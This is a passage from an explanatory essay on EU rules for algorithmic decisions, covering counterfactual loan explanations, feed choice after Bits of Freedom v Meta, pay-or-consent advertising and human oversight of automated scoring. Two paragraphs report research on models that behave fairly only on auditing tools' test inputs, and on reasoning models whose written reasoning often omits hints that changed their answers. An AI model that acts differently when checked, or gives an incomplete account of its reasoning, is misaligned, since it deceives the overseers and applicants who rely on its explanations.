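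The exemption for older systems is a bigger problem, because it exempts them from everything in the Act except the bans, and therefore from Article 86. On a plain reading, every scoring system that a private bank uses in December 2026 is an older system, so the right may exist in law but be unusable against a bank. A court could read the provisions more generously, but a refused applicant would be unwise to count on it.

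### A score of 42

The explanation that the Court of Justice suggested to the Vienna judges is counterfactual, meaning it states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) had proposed this approach for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change to get a better result in future.

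Suppose the bank in the loan example uses this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 50:

Score = 20 + (monthly income in euros ÷ 100) + (3 × years at current address) − (8 × missed payments)

The applicant earns €2,400 a month, has lived at her address for two years and has one missed payment on file. Her score is 20 + 24 + 6 − 8 = 42, which is eight points too low. The table compares it with what she would have scored in other circumstances.

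| Circumstances | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she applied | 20 + 24 + 6 − 8 | 42 | Refused |
| No missed payment | 20 + 24 + 6 − 0 | 50 | Approved |
| Income of €3,200 | 20 + 32 + 6 − 8 | 50 | Approved |
| Income of €2,600 and four years at her address | 20 + 26 + 12 − 8 | 50 | Approved |
| Income of €3,200, but she has just moved | 20 + 32 + 0 − 8 | 44 | Refused |
| Income of €3,200, but the bank now deducts 12 points per missed payment | 20 + 32 + 6 − 12 | 46 | Refused |

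The second row is the most useful to her. If the bank writes that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment, and she has never missed one, she knows which record to dispute. She can then find the stranger's debt and ask for its removal. If the missed payment is hers, the third row gives her a rough idea of how far she is from qualifying for a loan.

A list of "main reasons" would be less clear, because the order depends on whom the bank compares her with. Compared with someone who earns €3,000, has spent four years at one address and has missed no payments, she loses six points on income, six on address and eight on the missed payment, so the missed payment comes first. If that person earned €4,000 instead, she would lose 16 points on income, and income would come first. The bank could honestly give either answer. A counterfactual avoids this problem because it compares her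 score with the bank's actual cut-off.

It also reveals fairly little. A competitor could work out from the second and third rows that this bank treats one missed payment like €800 of monthly income, but not how it treats anything else. A bank would struggle to argue that two such sentences reveal its whole model, although someone who collected thousands of them could reconstruct a good deal of it.

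### Where counterfactuals fail

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) examines the conditions under which this kind of advice works. They include that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do and that the model stays the same, and either can easily fail.

The applicant cannot undo a payment she really missed or simply decide to earn a third more. Some facts, such as age, are beyond anyone's control. A counterfactual about them is no use as advice, but it can still be valuable as evidence. If a bank had to tell her that it would have approved a man with the same file, she would have the beginnings of a discrimination claim.

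Changes can also affect each other. In the fifth row of the table, she gets the higher income by taking a job in another city, loses her two years at the old address and scores only 44. The bank's statement about income was correct only if everything else stayed the same, which it often doesn't when people change jobs.

In the last row, she stays at her address and soon gets a pay rise to €3,200, but by then the bank has changed how it treats missed payments and refuses her again. The explanation accurately described the first decision, but she took it as a promise about the next one. The Court's ruling concerns what would have led to a different result at the time, so it does not oblige the bank to keep its model unchanged. Banks have good reasons to update their models, for instance when more borrowers default, but they could at least date their explanations and warn that the criteria may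 change, or honour the old criteria for a few months.

Being able to choose the counterfactual also gives the bank some power. All three approved rows in the table are true, so a bank that wanted to avoid arguments about its records could mention only her income, and she would never learn about the missed payment. Giving her several counterfactuals, including any that rest on a record she could dispute, would make it harder for the bank to avoid those arguments.

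She also cannot learn from a counterfactual whether the formula is any good. She might reasonably ask why a year at the same address should be worth three points, when tenants often have to move because a landlord sells. The bank would need evidence about repayment to answer that, and an explanation of her score does not contain any.

### Do explanations help people?

Experiments suggest that explanations help people a little in predicting what a system will do, and do more to make them feel satisfied. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Volunteers who saw counterfactuals predicted more accurately than those who saw no explanation, but no more accurately than those who saw ordinary causal explanations. They still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. Volunteers also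 handled facts that fall into categories better than quantities, which suggests that "no missed payment" may be easier to grasp than "an income of €3,200".

People can understand how a system works and still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Only some could see how the model calculated its prices. When the model used only a few factors, those participants were better at predicting its output. But seeing the calculation made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. This finding seems to support the Court of Justice's preference for short explanations over formulas.

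There is less evidence about contesting decisions. Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a loan scenario and varied whether it included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the outcome. Explanations made people think better of the information they had received, while a way to contest the outcome made the procedure seem fairer, so a bank cannot replace an appeal with a good explanation. But the study measured how fair the process seemed, not whether anyone won an appeal.

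*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports a field experiment with more than 400,000 American student borrowers. Those who were sent messages saying they could look up their credit score went on to make fewer late payments, and their scores rose slightly. This is encouraging because the borrowers were managing real debts. But they learned mainly what their score was, and none of them had to challenge a refusal.

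Newer systems let people ask questions. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, gave people judging loan applications either a dashboard of explanations or a chat interface. The chat interface improved their understanding of the AI system, but both groups relied too much on the system's advice, and a chat version powered by a large language model increased this over-reliance. The participants were in the position of a bank's reviewer. An applicant who trusts a fluent answer too much might, for example, give up an appeal she would have won.

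### Explanations that sound right

An explanation can gain people's trust without informing them. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) found in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* that people trusted a system about as much when its explanations had no real content as when it gave real ones. A letter stating that "our system assessed your application using your data" may therefore reassure an applicant without explaining the decision.

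Explanations can also be false. Many companies explain complex models with separate tools, which feed a model slightly altered versions of a person's record and measure how its output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), named after two popular tools, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that detected these artificial records. The models discriminated on real people's records but not on the artificial ones, so the tools often attributed biased decisions to harmless factors. An applicant who read such an explanation could not tell that it was false, though a bank would have to deceive people deliberately to produce one this way, and probably few would.

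Language models can mislead without anyone intending it. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Both companies have since replaced these models, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a bank that uses a chatbot to write its refusal letters should not rely on it for the reasons. The bank could calculate the counterfactual from its scoring system and use the chatbot only to put it into plain words.

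One response is to avoid models that need a separate explanation. Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a simple model is often about as accurate as an opaque one, particularly with well-organised data such as credit records. With a formula like the one above, the calculation itself is the explanation. Lenders may reply that even a small gain in accuracy is worth a lot of money across a million loans, and that it lets them approve some people whom a simpler model would refuse. That could be true of a particular bank, but the bank should have to show that it is.

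Another response is to check explanations against the system. Counterfactuals are well suited to this, because anyone with access to the model can enter the same application without the missed payment and see whether it scores 50. An authority that receives the model in a dispute over trade secrets could run this test in minutes, and could also change the applicant's sex or postcode to look for reasons the bank left out. The applicant cannot run these tests herself, because she has only her own file and its result.

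## When is a choice real?

Someone who understands exactly how a system affects her may still have no way to avoid it. EU law often deals with this by requiring companies to offer a choice, such as a switch that turns off profiling in a social media feed. How much the switch helps depends on whether people know about it, what feed they get instead, what they lose by using it and how long profiling stays off.

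### Conditions of a real choice

Suppose the woman who saw the loan advertisement would prefer a feed without profiling. She can choose one only if she knows her app offers it. The feed also has to be usable. If she joined to keep up with friends, a feed full of posts from large brands is not much of an alternative. She should face no penalty for refusing profiling, and the setting should last until she changes it.

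The condition about penalties is the hardest to apply, because every alternative has disadvantages. It helps to ask whether a disadvantage follows from the refusal itself. If a user refuses profiling, a video app can't suggest videos to suit her taste, so that loss is hardly a penalty. Stopping her from sending messages would be a penalty, because messages work without profiling. A fee is harder to classify, since a company that earns less from her may have a fair reason to charge.

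A company can meet all but one of these conditions and still leave people without a real choice. For example, a clearly labelled switch to a good alternative is of little use if the app turns profiling back on overnight.

### The legal right to a feed without profiling

Two articles of the Digital Services Act deal with recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what users see. Golunova (2025) explains in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* that Article 27 applies to online platforms generally. Platforms must state in their terms and conditions the main criteria their systems use and any options users have for changing them. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that is directly and easily accessible.

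Article 38 adds a duty for the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must provide "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that does not rely on profiling, according to the text on Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* page. An app like Instagram must therefore offer such an option for several systems, including those behind its home page and its short videos, called Reels.

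The alternative does not have to be chronological, so a platform could comply by showing everyone in a country the same popular posts. The alternative does not have to be the default either, so a user who does nothing gets whichever feed the company prefers. Neither article explicitly states how long a person's choice must last, or what a company may take away from people who refuse profiling.

Under EDPB guidelines (2025), platforms should present the options equally and not nudge people towards the one that uses profiling. While the option without profiling is on, they should also stop collecting and processing personal data for profiling. Otherwise the woman would see a different feed, but the platform would keep building a profile of her that it could use if she switched back.

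### Bits of Freedom v Meta

In September 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over the feeds on Facebook and Instagram, and a Dutch court had to decide how long a user's choice of feed must last. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the group complained that the option without profiling was hard to find and that the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved to another section. It also complained that people who chose the alternative got a different interface that lacked some important functions.

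On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38. The judges did not accept that people deliberately ask for profiling again when they move from one part of an app to another. They held that making people repeat their choice causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. A person who opens Instagram ten times a day, for example, would have to refuse profiling 3,650 times a year, even if she never left the home page.

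The court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices when they close the app or change section, and to make the option directly and easily accessible where it was not. Meta had argued that any order should lapse after the Dutch elections on 29 October and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri reads the two arguments together as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply. That may be too strong, since lawyers often make arguments that don't fit together in the hope that one succeeds. But Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, which suggests that its estimate was too high.

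On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, because it thought the original cap was too small an incentive for a company as wealthy as Meta. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new cap after 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for a cap of €100 million.

The group lost on another point. It argued that Instagram users would not realise that a small "v" beside the words "For You" leads to the other feed. The judges found it plausible enough that people recognise the symbol as a downward arrow that opens a menu. They may be right about regular app users, but someone who recognises the menu doesn't necessarily know that it contains a feed without profiling.

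Neither court ruled on the complaint that the missing functions are a penalty for refusing, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a specific claim to it. The case therefore established that the setting must last and that people must be able to find it, but not how good the alternative has to be.

The ruling is also provisional. Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law for this appeal only, and told the court it would dispute the finding in full proceedings. In May it took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri notes that if Meta wins there, it could give Dutch users the same feed as people elsewhere in the EU, who have the same legal rights but did not get the new design.

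The independent audits that the Digital Services Act requires had missed the problem. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), an analysis of such audits, quotes Meta's auditors at EY, who inspected the service and found that the control on Facebook "was available and was directly and easily accessible". The analysis criticises this kind of audit for overlooking how users experience the controls. An auditor would have learned more by watching twenty ordinary people look for the setting, then asking them to close the app and open it again.

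Like Meta, YouTube has faced such a complaint. In March 2026, European Digital Rights accused it of making its option without profiling "counter-intuitive and difficult to access" (EDRi, 2026). No regulator has yet upheld this allegation.

### How many people switch?

Public figures on how many Europeans use these options are hard to find. The Commission was still looking for them in August 2025, when it invited bids for research partly on how often people switch to a feed without profiling. The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* calls European uptake "modest" but gives no number.

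*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24% of active American users of X surveyed in 2023 said they were using the chronological feed, although the algorithmic feed was the default. X offered the two feeds as separate tabs, which are easier to notice than an option inside a menu. The figure is self-reported and covers one platform, so it shows only that a substantial minority can choose a chronological feed when it is easy to see.

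Many Europeans don't know what the law offers them. In a nine-country survey by the Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO), only about a fifth of people were aware of the Digital Services Act (DSA). *Many users are unfamiliar with their rights on online platforms*, a page by the Dutch regulator ACM, describes similarly low awareness in the Netherlands. People can find a setting without having heard of the law behind it, so WIK's *Consumer experiences with DSA-related settings and handling problematic content*, a German survey of 3,252 people, provides more direct evidence. Some respondents actively managed their settings, while others did not know that certain options existed. Many gave up partway through a change if they expected it to have far-reaching consequences.

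Companies tend to treat low uptake as proof that people do not want the alternative, but The Next Web suggests that it may instead reflect how well companies have hidden the option. Uptake alone cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 users would prefer a feed without profiling, but only one in five of them knows the option exists, and half of those give up before they finish changing the setting. Thirty people switch, or 3% of all users. Uptake would also be 3% if everyone knew about the option, the switch worked perfectly and only thirty people wanted it.

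Opinion polls suggest more demand than that. People vs Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender* reports that most people in the EU want profiling in feeds turned off, with support for a ban on profiling by default reaching 77% in Ireland. However, People vs Big Tech campaigns for that change. Agreeing with a pollster is also easy, and some respondents might miss their personalised feed after a week.

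### What happens when people leave the algorithm

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people switch off recommendations, and that satisfaction falls sharply too. He argued that companies, brands and publishers fill up a chronological feed because they post so often. The Next Web replies that lower engagement does not harm users, and that Instagram's ranked feed taught brands to post so much in the first place. This is a fair answer on engagement, but it does not address satisfaction. If people like a feed without recommendations much less, it may not be a usable alternative. However, Mosseri gave no figure for satisfaction, and how a company builds the alternative affects how much people like it.

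The independent study *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (2023) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for its users with those in a chronological timeline. Users only slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, which contained more emotional and partisan posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend longer on the platform, so time spent there is a poor guide to how much people like what they see.

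*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports a simulation of the same platform, now called X. In the simulation, a chronological feed reduced engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although engagement rose in about a third of cases. Users also spread their attention more evenly across the accounts they follow. The simulated users could see only prominent accounts they had already retweeted, so the model leaves out new accounts they might have discovered.

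An experiment by Gauthier and colleagues shows that the timing of a choice can matter. They randomly assigned 4,965 users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who were assigned to the algorithmic feed shifted towards more conservative views on several current issues. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party loyalties did not change significantly.

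People who switched the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, showed no comparable change in their views. An earlier study with Meta, during the 2020 US election, also found that replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed did not detectably change people's political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching it off. Many had instead taken the Meta result to mean that feed algorithms have little political effect.

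Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, and most of them had chosen it over the default, so they may react to an algorithm differently from everyone else. Still, the explanation makes sense, and it reveals a limit to the right in Article 38. A person who turns off profiling after five years keeps the list of accounts that profiling helped to build. She would have more control if the platform asked her about profiling when she joined, or let her see which accounts she had followed on its recommendation.

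### Defaults and choice screens

How a company asks can matter as much as when it asks. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to become donors. When the default was to donate, 82% remained donors. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% chose to donate. The low figure in the first group therefore reflected the form's default more than people's views on donation.

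The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU regulation for the largest digital companies, applies this idea to browsers and search engines. Since March 2024, these "gatekeepers" have had to let people change default services easily. They also have to show choice screens, which ask people to pick from a list of the main providers when they first use certain services. Users cannot overlook the option to choose, and the provider they pick becomes the default.

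Some small browsers gained from this quickly. Reuters reported in April 2024 that Aloha, a browser from Cyprus, had increased its EU users by 250% in March. But a browser that starts with 0.1% of the market and grows by 250% still has only 0.35%.

Studies of search engines also suggest that a choice screen alone changes fairly little. Before the Digital Markets Act, Google had to introduce one on Android phones in Europe after a competition case. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo found in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* that Google's share fell only slightly in Europe, but fell much more after a similar measure in Russia, where Yandex was already a strong rival. A choice screen helps people most when they know and like one of the alternatives.

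For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with American computer users. Making Google users actively choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only about one percentage point. But when the researchers paid people to try Bing for two weeks, a third of them wanted to keep it. When the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back, apparently out of inattention.

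These results can support either side of the argument about choice. Google can point out that most people pick its search engine when asked, which is good evidence that they prefer it to the others on the list. However, people can't have an informed preference about a service they have never used. They would learn more from a trial period than from a longer list, but it would be impractical for regulators to pay everyone in Europe to try Bing.

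### Paying to avoid tracking

The Digital Markets Act also requires gatekeepers to get people's consent before combining their personal data across services. In November 2023, Meta began asking Europeans to either agree to personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram or pay for a version without advertisements. The subscription cost €9.99 a month on the web (about €120 a year) and €12.99 a month on a phone (about €156 a year).

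Meta defends charging users who refuse personalised advertising by arguing that advertising pays for its free service, and that personalised advertising pays best. The Court of Justice gave this argument some support in a 2023 dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, when it said that people who refuse must get an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Newspapers had offered readers a similar deal for years, and a company doesn't normally have to provide its product at a loss.

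The reply is that some people can't realistically refuse. A reader who dislikes a newspaper's terms can buy another paper, but someone whose friends and local clubs are all on Facebook can't move them to another network. The fee is also hardest on people with little money. The woman in the loan example had been reading about overdrafts, so she would be among the least able to pay to keep that fact out of her advertising profile. In April 2024, the EU's data protection authorities jointly advised that large platforms usually won't obtain valid consent if people can only pay or agree. They recommended also offering a free version with less intrusive advertising.

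The Commission reached a similar conclusion under the Digital Markets Act. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million because the company's original model had not given people a less personalised but otherwise equivalent service. Meta had already changed its offer in November 2024, letting people use the apps free of charge with less personalised advertisements, some of which they could not skip for a few seconds. This looks like a penalty if the test is whether refusal leads to a disadvantage, because less personalised advertisements don't need to be unskippable. Meta could answer that less relevant advertisements earn less and that it has to make up the difference.

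After further talks, Meta agreed to offer another choice from January 2026. The European Commission (2025) describes the options as sharing all one's data for fully personalised advertisements, or sharing less for "more limited personalised advertising". This is a better choice than paying or agreeing, because refusing no longer costs money. But people who choose the second option still share some data, so a platform might still show the woman loan advertisements because of her age or where she lives. As with feeds, much also depends on whether Meta presents the two options equally and how the second one works in practice.

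### Refusing to go online

Settings don't help people who can't or don't want to use a digital service at all. Since the Digital Rights Declaration leaves offline access to other policies, whether these people can get a service offline depends mostly on national law and a few court rulings.

In June 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the government could require foreigners to apply online for certain residence permits, but only if it helped people who had difficulty doing so. It also had to provide another way to apply for those who could not manage even with help. The judges considered how complicated the procedure was and how much depended on it, since a foreigner who cannot file an application may lose the right to stay.

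Courts considered a similar question when two men in Germany wanted to pay their broadcasting fee in banknotes. The Court of Justice ruled in January 2021 that public bodies must in principle accept euro cash, but that countries may limit this in the public interest if the limit is proportionate. One such reason is the cost of collecting cash from millions of households. In 2022 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the two men because they had bank accounts, but decided that the broadcaster had to make an exception for people who could not get one.

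Both rulings protect people who can't use the digital route, but not those who would rather avoid it. Denmark does the same with official letters, which residents receive in a digital mailbox unless they qualify for an exemption. This is a sensible way to direct help to those who need it most, but it is narrower than the principle that people should be able to choose. A woman who can use the website but doesn't trust it with her medical records can't claim an exemption, and those who do qualify may have to prove to an official that they can't cope.

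Some laws go further. Norway strengthened its right to pay in cash in October 2024, and customers in most shops can use it without giving a reason. The EU's 2024 law on digital identity wallets, which are phone apps for proving who you are, makes the wallets voluntary. It also forbids restricting or disadvantaging people who seek a service or a job without using one, which is the clearest ban on penalties for refusal among these examples. But the law preserves only the other ways to identify oneself that already exist, and some of those are digital too.

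It is hard to count the people whom online-only services shut out. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, about 6% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had never used the internet in 2023, and only 56% had at least basic digital skills. The 6% figure is too low as a measure of exclusion, because it leaves out people over 74 and anyone who can send a message but not complete a benefit application. Counting the other 44% who lack basic skills as excluded would exaggerate the problem, since many of them manage simple tasks or get help from a relative. But someone who needs her son to log in for her may have to show him her debts or her diagnosis.

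Providers mainly object to the cost of keeping other routes open. The British government estimated in its *Digital Efficiency Report* (2012) that a telephone transaction cost almost 20 times as much as one online, and an in-person transaction about 50 times as much. Spending on counters leaves an office less money for the services themselves, and most people prefer not to queue.

An office that moves applications online can keep a counter open and still make most of the saving, provided few people use it. Suppose it handles 100,000 applications a year, at 20 cents each online and €10 each in person. Handling them all in person would cost €1 million, and handling them all online would cost €20,000. If 5% of applicants came to the counter, the total would be €69,000, so the office would still keep 95% of the saving. The real saving would be smaller, because a counter needs a room and staff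 even on a quiet day. Agencies can reduce this expense by sharing premises, as in the "France services" centres, where people get help with several agencies' procedures. Closing the last counter also shifts some of the work of helping applicants to families, librarians and charities, whose time does not appear in the office's accounts.

Offline access has a more basic limit when software makes the decision. If the loan applicant fills in a paper form at a branch, an employee will probably type her answers into the same scoring system that the website uses. Applying in person then gives her no choice about how the bank assesses her.

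## Does human oversight give people control?

A bank's software scores a loan applicant even if she applies on paper. EU law addresses this mainly through human oversight, but the overseer works for the bank and may never hear from the applicant.

### Whose control?

Promises to keep people in control of AI can refer to any of four groups.

| Who has control | Example | What they can do | What they cannot do |
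|---|---|---|---|
| User | Someone scrolling through a feed | Change the settings or leave | Change how the software works |
| Overseer | A bank employee who checks scores | Override a result or stop the system | Correct mistakes in files she never opens |
| Affected person | A refused loan applicant | Correct her data and contest the result | Overrule the bank |
| Public | Legislators, regulators and courts | Test, restrict or ban a system | Look at every individual case |

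Giving one group more control does not automatically help another. For example, an overseer can use her power to refuse an applicant whom the software would have approved.

### What the AI Act requires of makers and deployers

The AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider that makes a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. For credit scoring, these duties start in December 2027.

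Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider can build safeguards into the system, tell the deployer which measures to take, or do both. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the system must enable its overseers to:

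- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Systems used for credit or housing decisions don't require confirmation by two people.

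According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic records for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. But they can organise their own resources, so a bank can largely decide how many overseers it employs and how many files each one checks. Banks can also meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

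The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of work. Providers have to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the bias also depends on the context in which people work. A software company can put a warning in its manual, but it does not set the workload at a bank that uses its software. The paper also says the awareness duty is likely to be hard to enforce. An inspector could check that the manual contains a warning, but could hardly establish whether an employee remembered it while working.

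There is still no official guidance on these duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines.

### Overriding a result and contesting one

An overseer with real authority can reverse a refusal in minutes, but only for files she looks at. Neither article requires her to open a file because the applicant asks.

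The applicant is in the opposite position. She knows which file is wrong, but she cannot change the result herself. Her rights, which come mainly from the GDPR, each do something narrower:

- By objecting, she can stop some uses of her data, such as marketing. This does not get her a loan.
- By correcting her data, she can have the stranger's missed payment removed from her credit file. In the earlier example this would raise her score from 42 to 50, but only if the bank calculated it again.
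- To benefit from the correction, she needs a new decision. The GDPR's right to human intervention can help her get one after an automated refusal, although the reviewer may still say no.

These rights and the overseer's power would work best together, because the applicant could point out the mistake and the overseer could correct the result. The AI Act does not connect the two, so whether this happens depends on the GDPR and on whether the bank has a complaints process that reaches someone with the power to override the result.

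### Twelve seconds per applicant

DG Humana describes a hypothetical housing clerk who has 40 minutes to check 200 ranked applicants, or 12 seconds each. She sees a one-line reason beside each name, and her employer tells her that she is the safeguard.

Twelve seconds is enough to read the name and the reason. If a proper check, with the applicant's file open, takes five minutes, checking all 200 applicants would take nearly 17 hours. In 40 minutes she could check eight of them, or 4% of the list.

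If the office has ten flats to offer, a small ranking mistake matters most around tenth place, so the clerk might open the eight files ranked seventh to fourteenth. That would not help an applicant who belongs near the top but is in 150th place because the software misread her income. The clerk has no reason to open that file unless the applicant contacts her.

For real control, the clerk would need at least five things, and the AI Act does not clearly guarantee all of them.

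| What she needs | What that means here | Is it in Articles 14 and 26? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A shorter list or more hours | Not mentioned |
| Competence | Knowledge of the housing rules and of the software's typical mistakes | Yes |
| Information missing from the ranking | The full file, and facts that only the applicant knows | Partly: she must be able to interpret the output |
| Authority | Power to move a name without asking a manager | Yes |
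| No penalty | No bad appraisal for working slowly or overriding often | Not mentioned |

Read generously, "necessary support" could include time and protection from penalties, but an employer could easily take it to mean a training course and a helpdesk.

More time would not supply the missing information. If an applicant's landlord gave her notice to move out last week, the clerk could not learn that from the ranking.

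The penalty for overriding a system can be subtle. If the clerk moves a family up the list and they later fall behind with the rent, her name is on the decision, whereas she can say she followed the system if she leaves a bad ranking alone. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the EU institutions' data protection regulator, the EDPS, warns that overseers may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right.

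The paper's Polish example shows several of these problems. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used software that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

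In May 2026 the EDPS turned its advice into a list of questions for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It asks, for example, whether overseers have a maximum workload per shift, whether they can pause the whole system without risking reprisals, and whether affected people have an accessible way to appeal. Following it would meet most of the clerk's needs, but it is a voluntary self-assessment and does not apply to a town's housing office.

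Another question on the checklist is whether the institution records and analyses every override. This is useful because a cluster of overrides can reveal a fault in the software. But a manager could use the records to find the clerk who overrides most and ask her to stop, so the employer would need to prevent that.

### Do professionals correct a discriminatory AI?

Even an overseer with time and authority may not correct unfair recommendations. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, tested this with hiring and lending professionals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the test.

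The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also played a game in which they received a small loan that tripled in value, then chose how much to pay back.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results from each person's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

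Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of them, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a fair AI and 477 from a generic one. Their pay depended partly on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

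The professionals followed both kinds of AI equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

This weak influence still changed the results. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences affected their decisions as much with an AI as without one, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants from their own country.

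The overseers let some of the generic AI's discrimination through, and they sometimes overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues describe these overrides as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice. The AI Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, but not of algorithm aversion. Warning a prejudiced overseer only about automation bias could make her even readier to ignore a fair recommendation.

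The experiment was artificial in some respects. The professionals earned only about €4 to €6 on average and could not ask an applicant for more information. Choosing between two strangers also differs from reviewing a refusal after a complaint. With a real job or loan at stake, the professionals might have taken more care, or followed their employer's habits more closely.

Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest the second possibility is realistic. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI. Thirteen volunteers are too few to generalise from, but their answers fit the Polish case, where advisers had the power to override the system but often lacked their managers' support for doing so.

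### When overseers trust the machine too much

In medicine, experiments have found the opposite problem. The EDPS describes one from 2023 in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience. In another, from 2021, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients did worse when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. The second result casts doubt on the idea that explanations will make overseers more critical.

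The difference may depend on what people think they are good at. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre believed they could judge individual cases better than an AI, particularly "soft" qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow may be less sure of her own judgment. The housing clerk could make both mistakes if she trusted a points calculation she doesn't understand and then moved a name because the applicant seemed pleasant on the phone.

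Agreement rates alone do not reveal which mistake overseers are making. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could mean blind trust or a good system. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, so the officers depart from the system in 50 of them:

- If the system is wrong in 100 cases, the officers leave at least 50 mistakes uncorrected, even if every departure is right.
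- If the system is wrong in only 20 cases, at least 30 of the departures are themselves mistakes.

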